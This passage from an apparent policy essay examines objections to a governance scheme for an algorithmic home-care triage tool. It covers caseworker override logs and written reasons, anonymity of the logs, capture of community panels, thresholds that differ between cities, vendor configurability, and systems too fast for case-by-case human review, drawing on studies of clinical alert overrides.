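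The evidence for SCAMPs comes mostly from hospitals that adopted them early, and few of the studies had a control group. Farias and colleagues, some of whom helped to create the method, acknowledge that failures are rarely published. The method also requires analysts and protected time for reviews, and can stall without them. A small agency should estimate the cost of both before it copies the design.

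### Whether written reasons discourage overrides

Having to justify a decision can make people less likely to make it. In an American trial, doctors had to write a reason when they prescribed antibiotics against guidelines. According to MDedge's *behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate of these prescriptions fell from 23.2% to 5.2%, while the control group's fell from 24.1% to 13.1%. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* puts the net effect at seven percentage points and reports that an earlier pilot with less statistical power found no significant effect.

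The prompt worked partly through embarrassment. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes the pilot, in which colleagues could read the doctor's reason in the patient's record. If the doctor left the field blank, the record stated that the doctor had given no justification. This pressure is useful when most departures are mistakes. At the home-care agency, it might have prevented some of the 18 good overrides for sick carers.

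Staff can also learn to complete the form without giving a reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 38% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43%. When they typed their own text, about two-thirds of the entries were nonsense, such as a row of Cs. Yet real comments can be very informative. *Cranky comments* searched clinicians' override comments for signs of irritation and found faults in 26% of all the alert rules in the system it studied.

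The agency can reduce the pressure by keeping reasons out of the applicant's file and telling caseworkers what the panel did with them. It could also ask caseworkers to write a sentence on a random tenth of the files where they agree with the tool, so that agreeing is not always easier. The objection still partly holds, because the log cannot include overrides that a caseworker considered and abandoned. The random phone calls can check for these indirectly. If the calls keep finding urgent cases that a caseworker had read and left in place, the agency should ask why.

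### Who sees the log

A log detailed enough to improve the tool can also be used to rank the caseworkers. However, much of the analysis does not require names. Al Wahsh and colleagues sorted overrides by occupation, hospital and department, which was enough to identify alerts that needed attention. The home-care panel could receive the reasons for overrides without the caseworkers' names, and a works agreement could bar managers from using the log in appraisals.

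In an office with six caseworkers, though, a manager may recognise who wrote a comment from its style or the time of day it was written. The five caseworkers on the panel almost certainly will. The agency also cannot check individual caseworkers for bias without linking overrides to names at some point. Rules on access reduce the risk of surveillance, but the objection still applies in a small office.

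### Panels that tire or lose their independence

People who need urgent home care are often too ill to attend meetings, and their carers have few free evenings. After two years, the members who still come may be the caseworkers, who attend during working hours, and one or two retired carers who have got to know the managers well. *Self-governing systems* lists this among the old problems of self-government. In 1911 Robert Michels called it the iron law of oligarchy, by which even democratic organisations tend to fall under the control of a few people who run them in their own interest.

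The city can pay members, provide a substitute carer during meetings, replace a third of the panel each year and hold some sessions by phone. It can keep the workload small by sending the panel only reasons that recur. New members should make their own decision about the ratio of five. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how people without AI expertise assess fairness, some participants changed their priorities as they engaged more deeply with the subject, so early answers may not reflect people's considered views.

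None of this stops whoever prepares the agenda from capturing the panel. If the agency's managers decide which overrides the analyst examines, the panel may never hear about sick carers. This objection is the hardest to answer. The best protection is to have some safeguards that don't depend on what the panel notices. The suspension rule applies even if nobody on the panel has read the latest report, and applicants can appeal without asking the panel.

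### Similar people, different treatment

Suppose a neighbouring city uses the same tool, but its panel considers a missed case only twice as bad as a false alarm. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. An applicant with a probability of 25% gets a visit within two days in the first city but may wait three weeks in the second. This could happen even if the cities were alike in every relevant way. Participants in *I think this is fair* mostly chose strict limits on unfairness, but the limits varied with personal preferences, so two panels drawn from the same population could easily disagree.

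Cities already differ in how many caseworkers they employ and how fast they respond, and a published ratio at least makes one difference visible. National law could set a minimum, for example by requiring every city to count a missed urgent case as at least three times as bad as a false alarm. This would move the second city's threshold to 25% and still let cities choose a higher ratio. Cities could also publish their rule changes, so that others can adopt the question about sick carers. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes "learning arenas" where authorities, companies and affected people could exchange such experience.

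These replies are good enough for deciding the order of visits, but not for deciding who is entitled to care, because an applicant can reasonably expect the same answer on both sides of a city boundary. Local panels should leave entitlement to the legislature, and they cannot vote to permit illegal discrimination.

### Many versions of one tool

Most of the panel's decisions do not require companies to build a different product for each city, which they may say they cannot do. The threshold is a setting, so 200 cities could use the same model, each with its own threshold. The agency can add the rule about sick carers after the model has produced its estimate.

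Changing the model itself costs more. If a panel asks the company to stop using age, the company has to retrain and retest the model, and the estimates will change for everyone. Even a new setting may need its own test. *EEFA* (2026) proposes a method for evaluating AI agents, which has not yet been validated empirically. The method would apply ethical requirements to each deployment, because a deployer's configuration affects how the agent behaves. A small city could share the cost of a common model with its neighbours and choose only its own threshold.

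Buyers are in a better position before they sign the contract. *Thinking Upstream* (2023) cites a proposal by Mulligan and Bamberger that governments use their purchasing power to demand designs that expose "value-laden features". A city could refuse to buy a tool whose threshold only the company can change. The objection is therefore weak for thresholds and added rules, but it still holds when each panel wants its own model.

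### Decisions too fast to review one by one

The home-care agency handles eight applications a day, so a caseworker has time to read a file and write a sentence. Many systems work much faster. In the first half of 2023, the Mayo Clinic's software interrupted staff with 3.7 million alerts. Asking staff for a thoughtful reason each time would have made the interruptions worse.

The clinic's panel of more than 30 specialists reviewed rules instead of individual cases. Of about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the hospital setting. Nurses overrode one of these, a prompt to request a suicide assessment, 98% of the time. The panel found that a diagnosis such as depression on a patient's general problem list could trigger the alert even if it was not the reason for admission. The panel did not need staff to explain thousands of individual overrides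 to find this.

This method depends on people who see the recommendations and can reject them. If software answers messages or blocks payments within a second, no caseworker has time to object, so the log contains no overrides. The agency can set limits in advance, check random samples and listen to complaints, but it loses the early warning that caseworkers gave about sick carers. A family whose payment the software wrongly blocked may be the first to notice the fault, and by then their rent may be overdue.
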